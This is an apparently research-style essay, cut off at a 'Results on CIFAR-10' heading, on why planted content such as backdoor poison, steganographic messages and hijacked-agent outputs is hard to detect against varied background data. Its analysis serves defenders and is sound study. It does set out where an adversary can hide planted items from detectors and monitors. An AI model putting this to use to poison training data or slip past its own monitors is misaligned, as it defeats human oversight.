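# How the background distribution decides whether planted adversarial content can be detected

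## Planted content, ordinary data and detectors that look for the unusual

Planted content is material that an adversary has inserted into ordinary data, such as a doctored photograph in an image classifier's training set, a message in the pixels of a holiday picture, or a few hundred documents in a crawl of the web. People who want to find such material often do not know what it looks like, so many detectors search for whatever is unusual. Their success depends on the background distribution, meaning the distribution of the unmanipulated data around the planted item.

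The same planted sentence can be easy or hard to detect, depending on the data around it. A crude program that looks for unfamiliar wording would immediately find "The violet ferry remembers eleven." in a file of ten thousand weather reports that all follow the pattern "Tuesday, cloudy, 14 degrees, light wind from the west". In a crawl of the web, the program would also flag a great many harmless lines from song lyrics, bad translations and amateur poetry.

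### Four settings

In backdoor data filtering, a defender searches a training set for poisoned examples, which an attacker has inserted or altered to change what a model learns. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, the trigger. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) found experimentally that 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, were enough to make a model assign close to 90% of triggered test images to the attacker's chosen class.

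In steganalysis, an analyst has to decide whether a cover, such as a photograph or a radio signal, contains a message that a sender has hidden in it. The background is the natural variation among covers with no hidden message.

Output monitoring applies to language models (programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that are already in use. A monitor checks what a model writes or does for the rare output that carries a hidden signal or shows that an outsider has taken control. The background is everything else the model produces.

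Training-data audits resemble backdoor filtering, but the auditor may have no trigger to look for. Each planted example can look innocent by itself even when the whole set shifts the opinions of a model trained on it.

### One model for all four

Ordinary items come from the background distribution, P. Planted items come from another distribution, Q, which the adversary chooses. If a share ε of a corpus is planted, an item drawn from it at random follows the mixture

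(1 − ε)P + εQ.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for data contaminated with undetected anomalies.

The share ε can be extremely small. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents installed a backdoor at every size, though 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor simply made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German. A larger corpus therefore lowers ε without protecting the defender.

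A detector of the unusual must first learn about P, usually from a reference sample of data that the defender believes to be clean. It then gives every item x an anomaly score. A standard choice in the review by Ruff and colleagues is −log p(x), where p is the estimated density of the background, so the score is high where ordinary data is scarce. The detector flags items that score above a threshold set by the defender. The true-positive rate is the share of planted items flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary items flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

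When a detector flags planted and clean examples at similar rates, a flag is almost no evidence that an example was planted. In the training-data audits of *Phantom Transfer* (2026), for instance, no defence flagged more than 6% of the planted examples, about the rate at which the defences flagged clean data, although some of them caught all the planted content in a control dataset.

This procedure does not refer to Q. Ruff and colleagues point out that some well-known methods implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the space of possible data. This is a poor assumption about an adversary, who can put Q where P is dense, though it may be a fair one about faulty machines. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that inputs with a backdoor trigger may overlap so heavily with clean ones that a search for unfamiliar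 data will not find them.

### Why false positives dominate

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 items, of which 250 are planted, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 planted items and nearly 10,000 ordinary ones, so only about 2.2% of its flags are correct. Catching every planted item would raise that figure only to 2.4%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 4.3%.

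Ignoring this arithmetic is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violence, gives the general rule that if a share π of cases is positive, at least half the flags are right only if the true-positive rate is at least (1 − π)/π times the false-positive rate. At π = 1% the ratio is 99. In the illustration it is 3,999, so a detector that catches 90% of the planted items can flag at most about one ordinary item in 4,400.

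How rare the planted content is depends on which data the defender searches. The 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 were 5% of a single class, and within that class the same rates of 90% and 1% would make more than four in five flags correct. But false flags can outnumber correct ones even when malicious content is fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, includes an example where 8 in every 100 queries are malicious and only 44% of the flagged queries are malicious.

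A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the background data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of hijacked agents, which are language models that take actions by themselves and have come under an outsider's control. One detector did well on the usual measure: given one attacked run and one ordinary run, it scored the attacked one higher about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same attacks and threshold, 11.7% of its alerts were correct when the background held only plainly benign runs, and 3.9% were correct when it held only "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. If the detector caught the 80% of attacks that its threshold was meant to catch, those figures imply false-positive rates of about 12% and 40%.

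### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory help describe such differences. The first, entropy, is the average unpredictability of a source, measured in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its tosses are easier to predict.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how readily an observer can tell samples of one distribution from samples of another. The divergence D(Q‖P) = Σ q log₂(q/p) is the average evidence, in bits, that one sample from Q provides against the idea that it came from P. Suppose the ordinary source P is a fair coin. If the planted tosses come from a coin Q with 90% heads, each provides 0.53 bits of evidence on average. If they come from a coin with 60% heads, each provides 0.03 bits, and an observer needs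 about eighteen times as many tosses to become equally sure. When P and Q are identical, the divergence is zero and detection is impossible, so *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) has to rule out this case at the start.

Planted content is hard to detect when it diverges only slightly from the background. High entropy in the background is not enough to hide it. A fair coin is as unpredictable as a coin can be, yet a long run of tosses with 90% heads is easy to tell apart from fair tosses.

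### Five meanings of "heterogeneous"

"Heterogeneous data" usually means varied data. For a detector, the term covers at least five different situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The simplest case is a background spread widely around a single centre. Suppose the background follows a bell curve and a planted item lies 3 units from the middle. If the standard deviation is 1 unit, fewer than three ordinary items in a thousand lie at least that far out. If it is 3 units, almost a third do. Biomedical data is often like this, according to Ruff and colleagues, with healthy people differing as much from one another as they do from sick people.

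A background can also consist of several compact groups that differ from one another, so an item may lie well within the overall range of the data and still belong to none of them. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) distinguishes global anomalies, which lie in sparse regions of the whole space, from local anomalies, which are sparse only compared with the ordinary data near them. When the groups differ in density, a single density threshold can miss a local anomaly beside a dense group and flag ordinary members of a sparse one. Such errors harm small groups. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) notes that classifiers for machine-written text wrongly flag people who write in non-dominant varieties of a language, and Bi and colleagues warn that a defence against poisoning may mistake a harmless subgroup for an attack.

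Web text also has a long tail, in which each item is rare but there are so many that encountering one is common. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a dog and a LaPerm among cats. The dog comes from a different source, while the LaPerm is an uncommon breed of cat. The methods for finding the two are essentially the same, so a detector tuned to catch dogs will also flag LaPerms.

High entropy is different from a large spread. A sequence that alternates between zero and a million has a large spread but no entropy, because each value determines the next. Random zeros and ones have the highest entropy that two symbols allow, even though their spread is small. The distinction matters in steganography, the practice of hiding messages, because a well-encrypted message looks like random zeros and ones and can pass for that kind of noise.

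Finally, the defender may not know the background well, even when the data are very orderly. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, recounts earlier tests of five defences that compare suspect data with a supposedly clean reference sample. Their performance collapsed even when less than 1% of the reference sample was poisoned. For one defence, a single poisoned image among 100 made the results worse than random selection.

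Experiments seldom separate these meanings. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, reports that most defences become fragile on ImageNet-1K, a large and varied collection of photographs, even when attackers poison little of it. This fits the idea that a varied background protects the attacker. But ImageNet-1K also differs from smaller test sets in size and resolution, so the result cannot show which of these properties, or which kind of variety, weakens the defences.

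### Judging an item and judging a corpus

A defender can ask whether a particular item is planted, or whether a corpus contains any planted content. The second question can have a clear answer even when the first does not.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey's "higher criticism" takes the share of results beyond a cut-off, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the expected fluctuation. For the psychologist's tests it is −0.43, which is no evidence of a real effect. Donoho and Jin compute the same quantity at many cut-offs and take the largest value. One use they propose is detecting covert communications,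 in which a few unknown radio frequencies carry slightly more power than usual.

Donoho and Jin (2014) simulated such a case in a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. Of a million scores, 0.1% came from a bell curve shifted upwards by 2 standard deviations, and the method clearly separated these collections from pure background. We can see how by counting the scores beyond 3 standard deviations. We would expect 1,350 from the background alone and about 1,507 with the shifted items included. The difference is more than four times the normal fluctuation, so the corpus is plainly suspect. Yet only about one in ten of the scores beyond 3 standard deviations belongs to a shifted item, and 84% of the shifted items fall below that threshold. In their theory, too, a defender can detect the presence of planted items without being able to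 identify them, within a certain range of rarity and strength.

This advantage depends on knowing the background very precisely. If the background's true standard deviation were 1% larger than the defender assumed, nearly 140 extra background scores would fall beyond the same line, almost as many as the shifted items add. Donoho and Jin encounter a version of this problem in gene data, where the observed scores do not follow the theoretical curve, and they rescale the scores before testing.

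Another corpus-level method estimates ε directly. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) collected peer reviews known to be human-written and had a language model generate others. They measured how often each adjective occurred in sentences of each kind, then found the mixture that best fitted reviews of unknown origin. Without classifying individual sentences, they estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The conditions favoured the method, however, because the share was large, nobody was designing text to defeat the test, and the researchers had samples of both P and Q.

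Counting the items that an item-level detector flags is a poor way to estimate how many were planted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare content, the false-positive rate dominates the error in this count. In the illustration above, the detector flags 1.02% of the corpus, about 41 times the true share of planted items. A standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. If the defender knows both rates, this gives exactly 250 planted items, the correct number. If the defender thinks the false-positive rate is 0.9% when it is 1%, the estimate is about 1,370.

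## How spread and mixture in the background limit a detector

The overlap between planted and ordinary content limits how well a detector that judges items one at a time can separate them. A defender who knows both distributions can calculate this limit exactly. A widely spread background lowers the limit. A background made up of several groups may leave it high, but a detector that models the background as a single group can still fail.

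### The best possible test

A defender who knows the background distribution P and the planted distribution Q can compute the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) for any item x, which is how many times more probable the item is under Q than under P. The likelihood-ratio test flags every item whose ratio exceeds a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate.

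The proof assumes a fixed limit on the false-positive rate. Flagging one more kind of item x adds p(x) to the false-positive rate and q(x) to the true-positive rate, so the defender should start with the items for which q(x)/p(x) is highest and continue until reaching the limit. Any other selection with the same false-positive rate replaces some of these items with ones that have a lower ratio, so it cannot catch more.

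An invented archive of office emails shows how the test works:

| Kind of email | Share of ordinary emails (P) | Share of planted emails (Q) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Report | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Newsletter | 9% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Poem | 1% | 0% | 0 |

A defender who can accept a false-positive rate of 9% should flag every newsletter, which catches 60% of the planted emails. If the limit is 1%, the defender should flag one newsletter in nine at random, which catches 6.7%. At the same 1% rate, a detector that flags unusual emails would flag poems, the rarest kind, and catch none of the planted emails.

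Defenders seldom know Q, so many use the low-density score, which depends only on p(x). This score gives the same ranking as the likelihood ratio would if q(x) were constant, but an adversary has no reason to make q(x) constant.

### A ceiling for every detector

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

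It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of items. A detector amounts to such a set, namely the items that it flags. The probability of this set under P is the false-positive rate, and its probability under Q is the true-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

For the emails, the distance is 0.51. Flagging all newsletters reaches this bound exactly, since 60% minus 9% is 51%. No larger model or better algorithm can exceed it using the same information about each item.

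Pinsker's inequality connects this bound with KL divergence. It states that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For one toss of a fair coin compared with one toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the inequality gives a limit just above 0.1, and the true distance is 0.1. If each coin is tossed 100 times, the distance between their results rises to about 0.7. A defender who can tell which items share a source may therefore exceed the detection limit for single items by judging them together.

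### Spread along one dimension

Suppose ordinary items follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation σ, and the adversary's changes raise an item's value by 3, so planted items follow the same curve around 3. For an item with value x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is (3x − 4.5)/σ². This increases with x, so the best possible test flags every item above a cut-off. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the cut-off must be 2.33σ.

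If σ is 1, the cut-off is 2.33 units, and about 75% of the planted items lie above it. If σ is 3, the cut-off rises to 6.98 units, and only about 9% do. In general, the true-positive rate is Φ(3/σ − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The rate depends only on the ratio of the shift to the spread, so an adversary could shift items by 9 units in the wider background and run the same risk of detection as with 3 units in the narrower one.

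In the earlier corpus of 1,000,000 items with 250 planted, the detector would raise about 10,000 false flags whether the background is narrow or wide. It would also flag about 187 of the planted items in the narrow background, but only about 23 in the wide one. To catch 75% of the planted items in the wide background, the defender would have to flag 37% of the ordinary data. Since the test is optimal, the defender can improve on this only with more information, such as another feature of each item.

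The total variation distance, which is the largest possible gap between a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, is 0.87 for the narrow background and 0.38 for the wide one. For the wide background, this bound allows a true-positive rate of 39% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the best test achieves only 9%. A detector reaches the full gap of 0.38 only by flagging everything above 1.5 units, which includes 31% of the ordinary items. The bound is therefore valid but loose at the low false-positive rates that defenders need.

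Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random anomalous item above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In this example the AUROC is 0.98 for the narrow background and 0.76 for the wide one. Although 0.76 is well above guessing, the detector misses 91% of the planted items in the wide background at a false-positive rate of 1%.

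All these figures are for a defender who knows the direction of the shift. A detector that flags low-density values must cover both tails of the distribution, and its true-positive rates at the same false-positive rate are about 66% and 6%.

### The direction of the shift

Real items have many features, and their total spread says little about how well a planted item can hide. The Mahalanobis distance measures a shift in units of the background's own variation:

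D = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ).

Here δ lists the planted shift in each feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of (δᵢ/σᵢ)², so a shift of a given size counts for more in a feature where the background varies less. When the planted items follow the same bell curve as the background but with a different centre, the best test catches a fraction Φ(D − 2.33) of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

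Suppose a background has two uncorrelated features, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. A shift of 3 units in the first feature gives D = 3 and a true-positive rate of 75%. Against the same background, a shift of 3 units in the second feature gives D = 0.3 and a true-positive rate of 2%, barely more than the false-positive rate.

Correlations between measurements also affect detection. Suppose a defender measures each document's length in words and in characters, scales both to a standard deviation of 1, and finds a correlation of 0.95. If a planted document is 0.7 above average in both, D is 0.71 and the test catches about 5% of such documents. If it is 0.7 above average in words and 0.7 below in characters, D is 4.4 and the test catches 98%, though neither measurement is unusual by itself. Detection depends on the variance along the planted direction that remains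 after the defender has used everything else to predict it.

Plain distance does not adjust for how much each feature varies. Ruff and colleagues note that features with wide ranges can dominate distance calculations and mask anomalies, which is one reason analysts rescale their data first. Spectral filtering of backdoored examples also depends on how large the planted shift is compared with ordinary variation.

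A defender who does not know the direction of the shift can use an item's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the background as its anomaly score. But this score adds up the ordinary variation in every direction. With 100 uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of an ordinary item averages 100 and has a standard deviation of about 14. A planted shift of 3 units adds 9 to the average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a defender using this score detects about 5% of planted items, while one who knows the direction detects 75%. With 10 features, the score is enough to detect about a quarter of planted items.

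In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. They used Mahalanobis distance in the models' representations to detect images from other collections. When they kept only the directions that best exposed the foreign images, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign images to choose those directions, so this was an oracle detector. Directions chosen for one foreign collection made detection worse on others. A defender who guesses which directions matter therefore risks discarding the one that the adversary uses.

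Sometimes no choice of directions helps, because the representation does not encode the difference. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. The classifier had learned to tell cats from vehicles, which does not require telling cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

### Rare is not the same as planted

Low density is not a reliable sign of planting, even when the defender has a perfect model of the background. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions each contain 95% of a distribution's probability. Treating the densest of these regions as "normal" is a choice, and which region is densest depends on how the defender represents the data.

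Which of two documents looks more normal can depend on the scale used to measure their length. Suppose the logarithms of document lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the median document has 1,000 words. If the defender computes density per word of length, a 200-word document has more than three times the density of a 2,000-word one, so it looks more normal. On the logarithmic scale, the 2,000-word document has nearly three times the density of the shorter one. Le Lan and Dinh show that suitable coordinates can give every item the same density, or produce any ranking an adversary might like. The likelihood ratio does not have this weakness, because a change of scale multiplies p(x) and q(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

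Detectors that flag low-probability items can also fail systematically. With a perfect model of the background, the average score −log p(x) of ordinary items is H(P), the entropy of the background. The average for planted items is H(Q) + D(Q‖P), their own entropy plus their divergence from the background. If H(P) exceeds this sum, planted items look more normal than ordinary ones on average. This happens when planted items are much more predictable than the background but diverge little from it.

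If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, an ordinary sequence of 100 tosses scores 47 bits on average. A planted sequence of 100 heads scores only 15 bits because it is the single most probable sequence, although fewer than three ordinary sequences in 100,000 are all heads. A detector that flagged unusually low scores as well as high ones would catch it, but Le Lan and Dinh show that such "typicality" tests also depend on the choice of coordinates.

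Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, demonstrated the effect with two image collections. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and SVHN contains simpler photographs of house numbers. After reducing each image to 1,024 roughly independent components, they trained a density model on one collection and tested whether it gave images from the other a lower likelihood. With CIFAR-100 as the background, the AUROC was 0.08, meaning the model nearly always gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it had learned from. Swapping the two collections raised the AUROC to 0.99.

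Such inversion is far from universal. Kim and colleagues applied a similar density model to 47 tabular datasets, such as medical and industrial measurements, and the AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one. The model's average AUROC of 0.86 was the best of the 14 methods compared. They attribute the difference from images to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations among features. In the image experiment, cutting the number of components from 1,024 to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.35 in the difficult direction and lowered it from 0.99 to 0.86 in the easy one.

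Even a crude idea of Q can help a detector more than a better model of P. A classifier that learns to separate ordinary items from examples of something else in effect estimates a likelihood ratio. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) treated one ImageNet class as normal and images of other classes as anomalies. A plain classifier needed only 64 random photographs as examples of "not normal" to outperform the earlier specialised detectors. With many more examples, its AUROC reached 97.7%, compared with 85.7% for the previous best method.

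The random photographs did not come from the anomaly classes used in the test, but they were still natural images of other objects. When the researchers blurred them, removing their fine detail, the advantage quickly shrank. An adversary who alters a few details of an ordinary photograph may produce an image that 64 random photographs represent poorly.

### Several groups and one wrong model

In one example, the background has two equally common groups, one around −5 and the other around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary plants an item at 0.

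A defender who models all the data with a single bell curve will find a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.1. The planted item sits exactly at the mean, so it looks like the most typical point under this model. In a model with two groups, the same item is five standard deviations from the nearest centre. The single curve overestimates the density of ordinary data at 0 by a factor of more than 50,000.

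Choosing the threshold carefully does not correct for a wrong model of the background. If the defender sets the single-curve detector to flag exactly 1% of ordinary items, it flags only items more than 7.3 units from 0. A detector that uses the distance to the nearer centre, with the same false-positive rate, flags items in the gap from about −2.4 to 2.4 as well as those at the far ends.

The background's overall spread does not make detection impossible here. If planted items vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, their total variation distance from the background is 0.98. Only the detector with the wrong model does badly on these two groups, whereas even the ideal detector does badly when the background is a wide bell curve.

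Neural networks can make the same mistake. *Anomaly Detection With Multiple-Hypotheses Predictions* (Nguyen, Lou and colleagues, 2018) studies autoencoders, which compress an image and then try to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. When several reconstructions are plausible, an autoencoder tends to produce their blurry average. The model assigns this average the highest likelihood, even though it resembles none of the real images.

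The researchers' remedy was a network with several outputs that scores each pixel against the output that matches it best. On photographs of a metal surface with scratches and dents, this cut the error from 6.8% to 1.5%. But training corrected only the best-matching output for each example, so the others could drift into regions without any real data and make anomalies there look normal. The researchers added a second network to penalise outputs that drifted this way.

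*Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to records of network traffic, card payments and insurance claims. It replaces the single centre of older methods with several "prototypes", found by clustering the data. An item's similarity to its nearest prototype contributes to its anomaly score.

### Experiments that widen the normal class

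A common experiment takes a collection of labelled images, declares some classes normal and tests whether a detector notices images from the remaining classes. By varying the number of normal classes, researchers can see how a more varied background affects detection. Most of the detailed figures come from 2020, and the detectors are now old, but the comparisons remain instructive:

| Detector and source | Images | AUROC, one normal class | AUROC, several normal classes |
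|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, Lee and Lee | MNIST | 0.91 | 0.79 (five classes) |
| Self-supervised, Lee and Lee | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.54 (five classes) |
| Self-supervised, Bergman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.62 (all but one) |
| Nearest neighbour, Bergman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.72 (all but one) |
| Self-supervised, Bergman and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 0.57 (all but one) |
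| Nearest neighbour, Bergman and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.71 (all but one) |

Self-supervised detectors learn from a task that needs no human labels, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. They treat an image as unusual if the network does this task badly on it. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection*, kept the same five anomaly classes and added normal classes one by one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, performance fell gradually. On CIFAR-10, it rose slightly with the second class before dropping almost to chance, so the particular classes matter as well as their number.

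Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) argue in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* that the self-supervised method works only if the network fails on unfamiliar images, but that with varied enough training data, the network learns the task so generally that it also succeeds on classes it has never seen.

Their own detector does not depend on such failure. It takes representations from a network already trained on ImageNet and measures an item's distance to its nearest neighbours among the ordinary data. This method can handle any number of groups, so a wrong assumption about that number can hardly explain why it still lost 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10. When every class except cats is normal, a cat has dogs and other animals as neighbours, so real overlap probably explains much of the loss. The source of the anomalies also changes, from nine classes in the easy version of the test to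 one in the hard version.

Recent results are more mixed. *KKA* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, reports that CIFAR-100 is easier when the normal data come from one narrow class than when they come from a broader class with five subclasses. It attributes this to the narrow class being more homogeneous. *NeuCoReClass AD* (2025) tested detectors on time series, such as sequences of sensor readings. With one normal class, several methods performed well, and its own was among the best, with a mean AUROC of 73%. The methods behaved very differently when all classes but one were normal, and its own method handled the variety better than most.

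In industrial inspection, mixing more categories into the background can have little effect on detection. *INP-Former++* (2025) trained one detector on all 57 product categories from three collections, rather than a separate detector for each collection. Each collection already contained several categories. The scores for whole images fell only slightly, from 99.8 to 99.6 on the first collection, 98.9 to 97.8 on the second, and 90.7 to 90.6 on the third. The anomalies were manufacturing defects, and adding bottles to the training data does not make a crack in a circuit board look more normal. The additional categories therefore barely increased the spread of the relevant part of the background.

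An adversary's planted content may resemble either a defect foreign to every group or a cat among dogs. Adding groups to the background does not necessarily hide the first kind, but each new group may bring the background closer to the second. These benchmarks cannot show which case will apply, because nobody chose their anomalies to evade the detector.

### Splitting the background

The natural remedy for a mixed background is to split it into groups and judge each item against its own group. The total variance of a mixture is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their centres, and splitting removes only the variance between centres. In the example with groups at −5 and +5, the variance is 1 within the groups and 25 between their centres, so splitting removes 25/26 of the total. When nearly all the variance is within the groups, splitting removes almost none of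 it.

The parts of a mixed background may be known in advance. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a mean daily temperature below freezing is normal in the Antarctic but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest. A detector given the place can use p(x | place) instead of the density p(x). A defender can likewise condition on a document's language or, in steganalysis, match the detector to the source of an image.

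Lee and Lee found that splitting the normal data can work well when someone supplies the groups. They trained a classifier to tell the normal classes apart and treated uncertain predictions as signs of an anomaly. With five normal classes, the AUROC was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.83 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.79 and 0.54 for the self-supervised detector that treated all normal data as one class. In another test, splitting photographs of cars into ten types instead of two raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.71.

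The benefit was greatest for anomalies close to the normal data, such as other breeds of dog when the normal class was spitz dogs. Across several ImageNet categories, the AUROC for close anomalies rose from 0.62 to about 0.73. For unrelated images, such as cauliflowers, the self-supervised detector remained better, with an AUROC of 0.87 against at most 0.83. The choice of groups also affected the AUROC, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.79 when Lee and Lee divided the same collection of mammals into four groups at different levels of the biological hierarchy.

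Splitting the background into parts leaves fewer samples in each one. A defender with 10,000 reference items can expect 100 of them, give or take about 10, to lie beyond the correct 1% threshold. In a part with 100 items, the defender can expect only one, give or take one, which is too few to estimate the threshold reliably.

Splitting the data also makes the covariance matrix less accurate. With 100 features, a matrix estimated from 10,000 normally distributed items inflates the average squared Mahalanobis distance of new ordinary items by about 1%. If the data is split into 50 parts of 200 items, each with its own matrix, the inflation rises to about 100%. New ordinary items then look much more unusual than they are, and a defender who relies on the theoretical threshold will get many false positives.

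Group membership is often uncertain as well. When Lee and Lee withheld the class labels and relied on visual similarity learned from the images, the average AUROC was 0.65 or 0.66, barely above the 0.62 for the detector without groups. The gain depended on how well the learned similarity matched the real classes. For a collection of living things, where neighbouring images belonged to the same class 81% of the time, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.74. For spitz dogs, where neighbours shared a class 57% of the time, it fell from 0.64 to 0.58 or 0.59.

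Planted items can also influence the groups. If enough of them resemble one another, clustering may put them in their own group, where each looks ordinary. Dong and colleagues reduce the effect of contamination by giving less weight in training to items far from every prototype. This should help against scattered anomalies, but it offers little protection once the planted items have their own prototype, unless the few labelled anomalies the method also uses include some of the same kind.

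Finally, the adversary can choose where to hide. Suppose half the ordinary data belong to a tight group with a standard deviation of 1 and half to a loose group with a standard deviation of 3. The defender knows which item belongs to which group and measures each from its group's centre. The adversary can shift an item in either group by 3 units. All three rules below flag 1% of the ordinary data overall, but they distribute the false positives differently:

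| Defender's rule | True-positive rate in the tight group | True-positive rate in the loose group |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off of 6.2 units in both groups | 0.1% | 15% |
| False-positive rate of 1% in each group | 75% | 9% |
| Same true-positive rate in both groups | 15% | 15% |

If both groups share one threshold, the adversary should hide planted items in the tight group, where that threshold is far too high. Separate thresholds look much better on average, with a true-positive rate of 42% on a benchmark that spreads planted items evenly between the groups. But an adversary who knows the groups will use only the loose one, where the rate is 9%.

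The defender can raise the guaranteed detection rate to about 15% by making the two groups equally risky for the adversary. But nearly all false positives then fall on the loose group, and the detector flags about 2% of that group's ordinary items.

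## Filtering backdoored examples by their place in a model's representations

Backdoor filters apply these calculations to a training set after a model has learned from it. A neural network encodes each input as a vector of internal values, called the input's representation, and the filters look for a small group of examples whose representations lie apart from the others with the same label. The filters depend on such a gap existing, an assumption researchers call latent separability. Whether a defender can detect the gap depends on how much the ordinary examples vary and how well the defender measures that variation, and some attacks leave no gap.

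### The spectral signatures method

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry introduced a widely used filter of this kind in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and then takes these steps for each label:

1. Collect the representations of all training examples with that label, usually from one of the network's later layers.
2. Subtract their average, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
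3. Find the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, which is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred representations.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the centre along this direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the attacker might have planted.

The defender then trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The method needs no reference sample and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the planted group stretching the cloud of representations so that the direction of greatest spread points towards the group.

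The filter discards a lot of clean data. If the defender allows for 250 planted images, it removes 375 from every class, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 images, it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. This 7% false-positive rate only makes the training set a little smaller, but it would be unworkable if a person had to check every flag.

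### How far apart the two groups must be

Let ε be the share of planted examples within one label, and let δ be the difference between the average clean representation and the average planted one. If both groups have variance σ² along the direction of δ, the variance of the mixture along that direction is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖².

The second term is the planted group's contribution, which must be large enough to make this direction stand out from every direction in which clean examples vary.

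The three researchers proved that the method can separate the groups if

‖δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is now an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Under this condition, some cut-off flags more than a share 1 − ε of the planted examples and less than a share ε of the clean ones.

At ε = 5% and σ = 1, the required distance is √120, or about 11. If σ is 3, it rises to about 33. Tripling the spread of the background raises the required distance as much as making the planted examples nine times rarer.

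These distances are much larger than the 3-unit shift that caught 75% of planted items in the earlier example with σ = 1. In that example, the defender knew the direction of the shift and the shape of both distributions. Here the defender must find the direction in the contaminated data, and the proof covers every distribution with the given variance, however heavy its tails. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work at shorter distances.

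### Results on CIFAR-10

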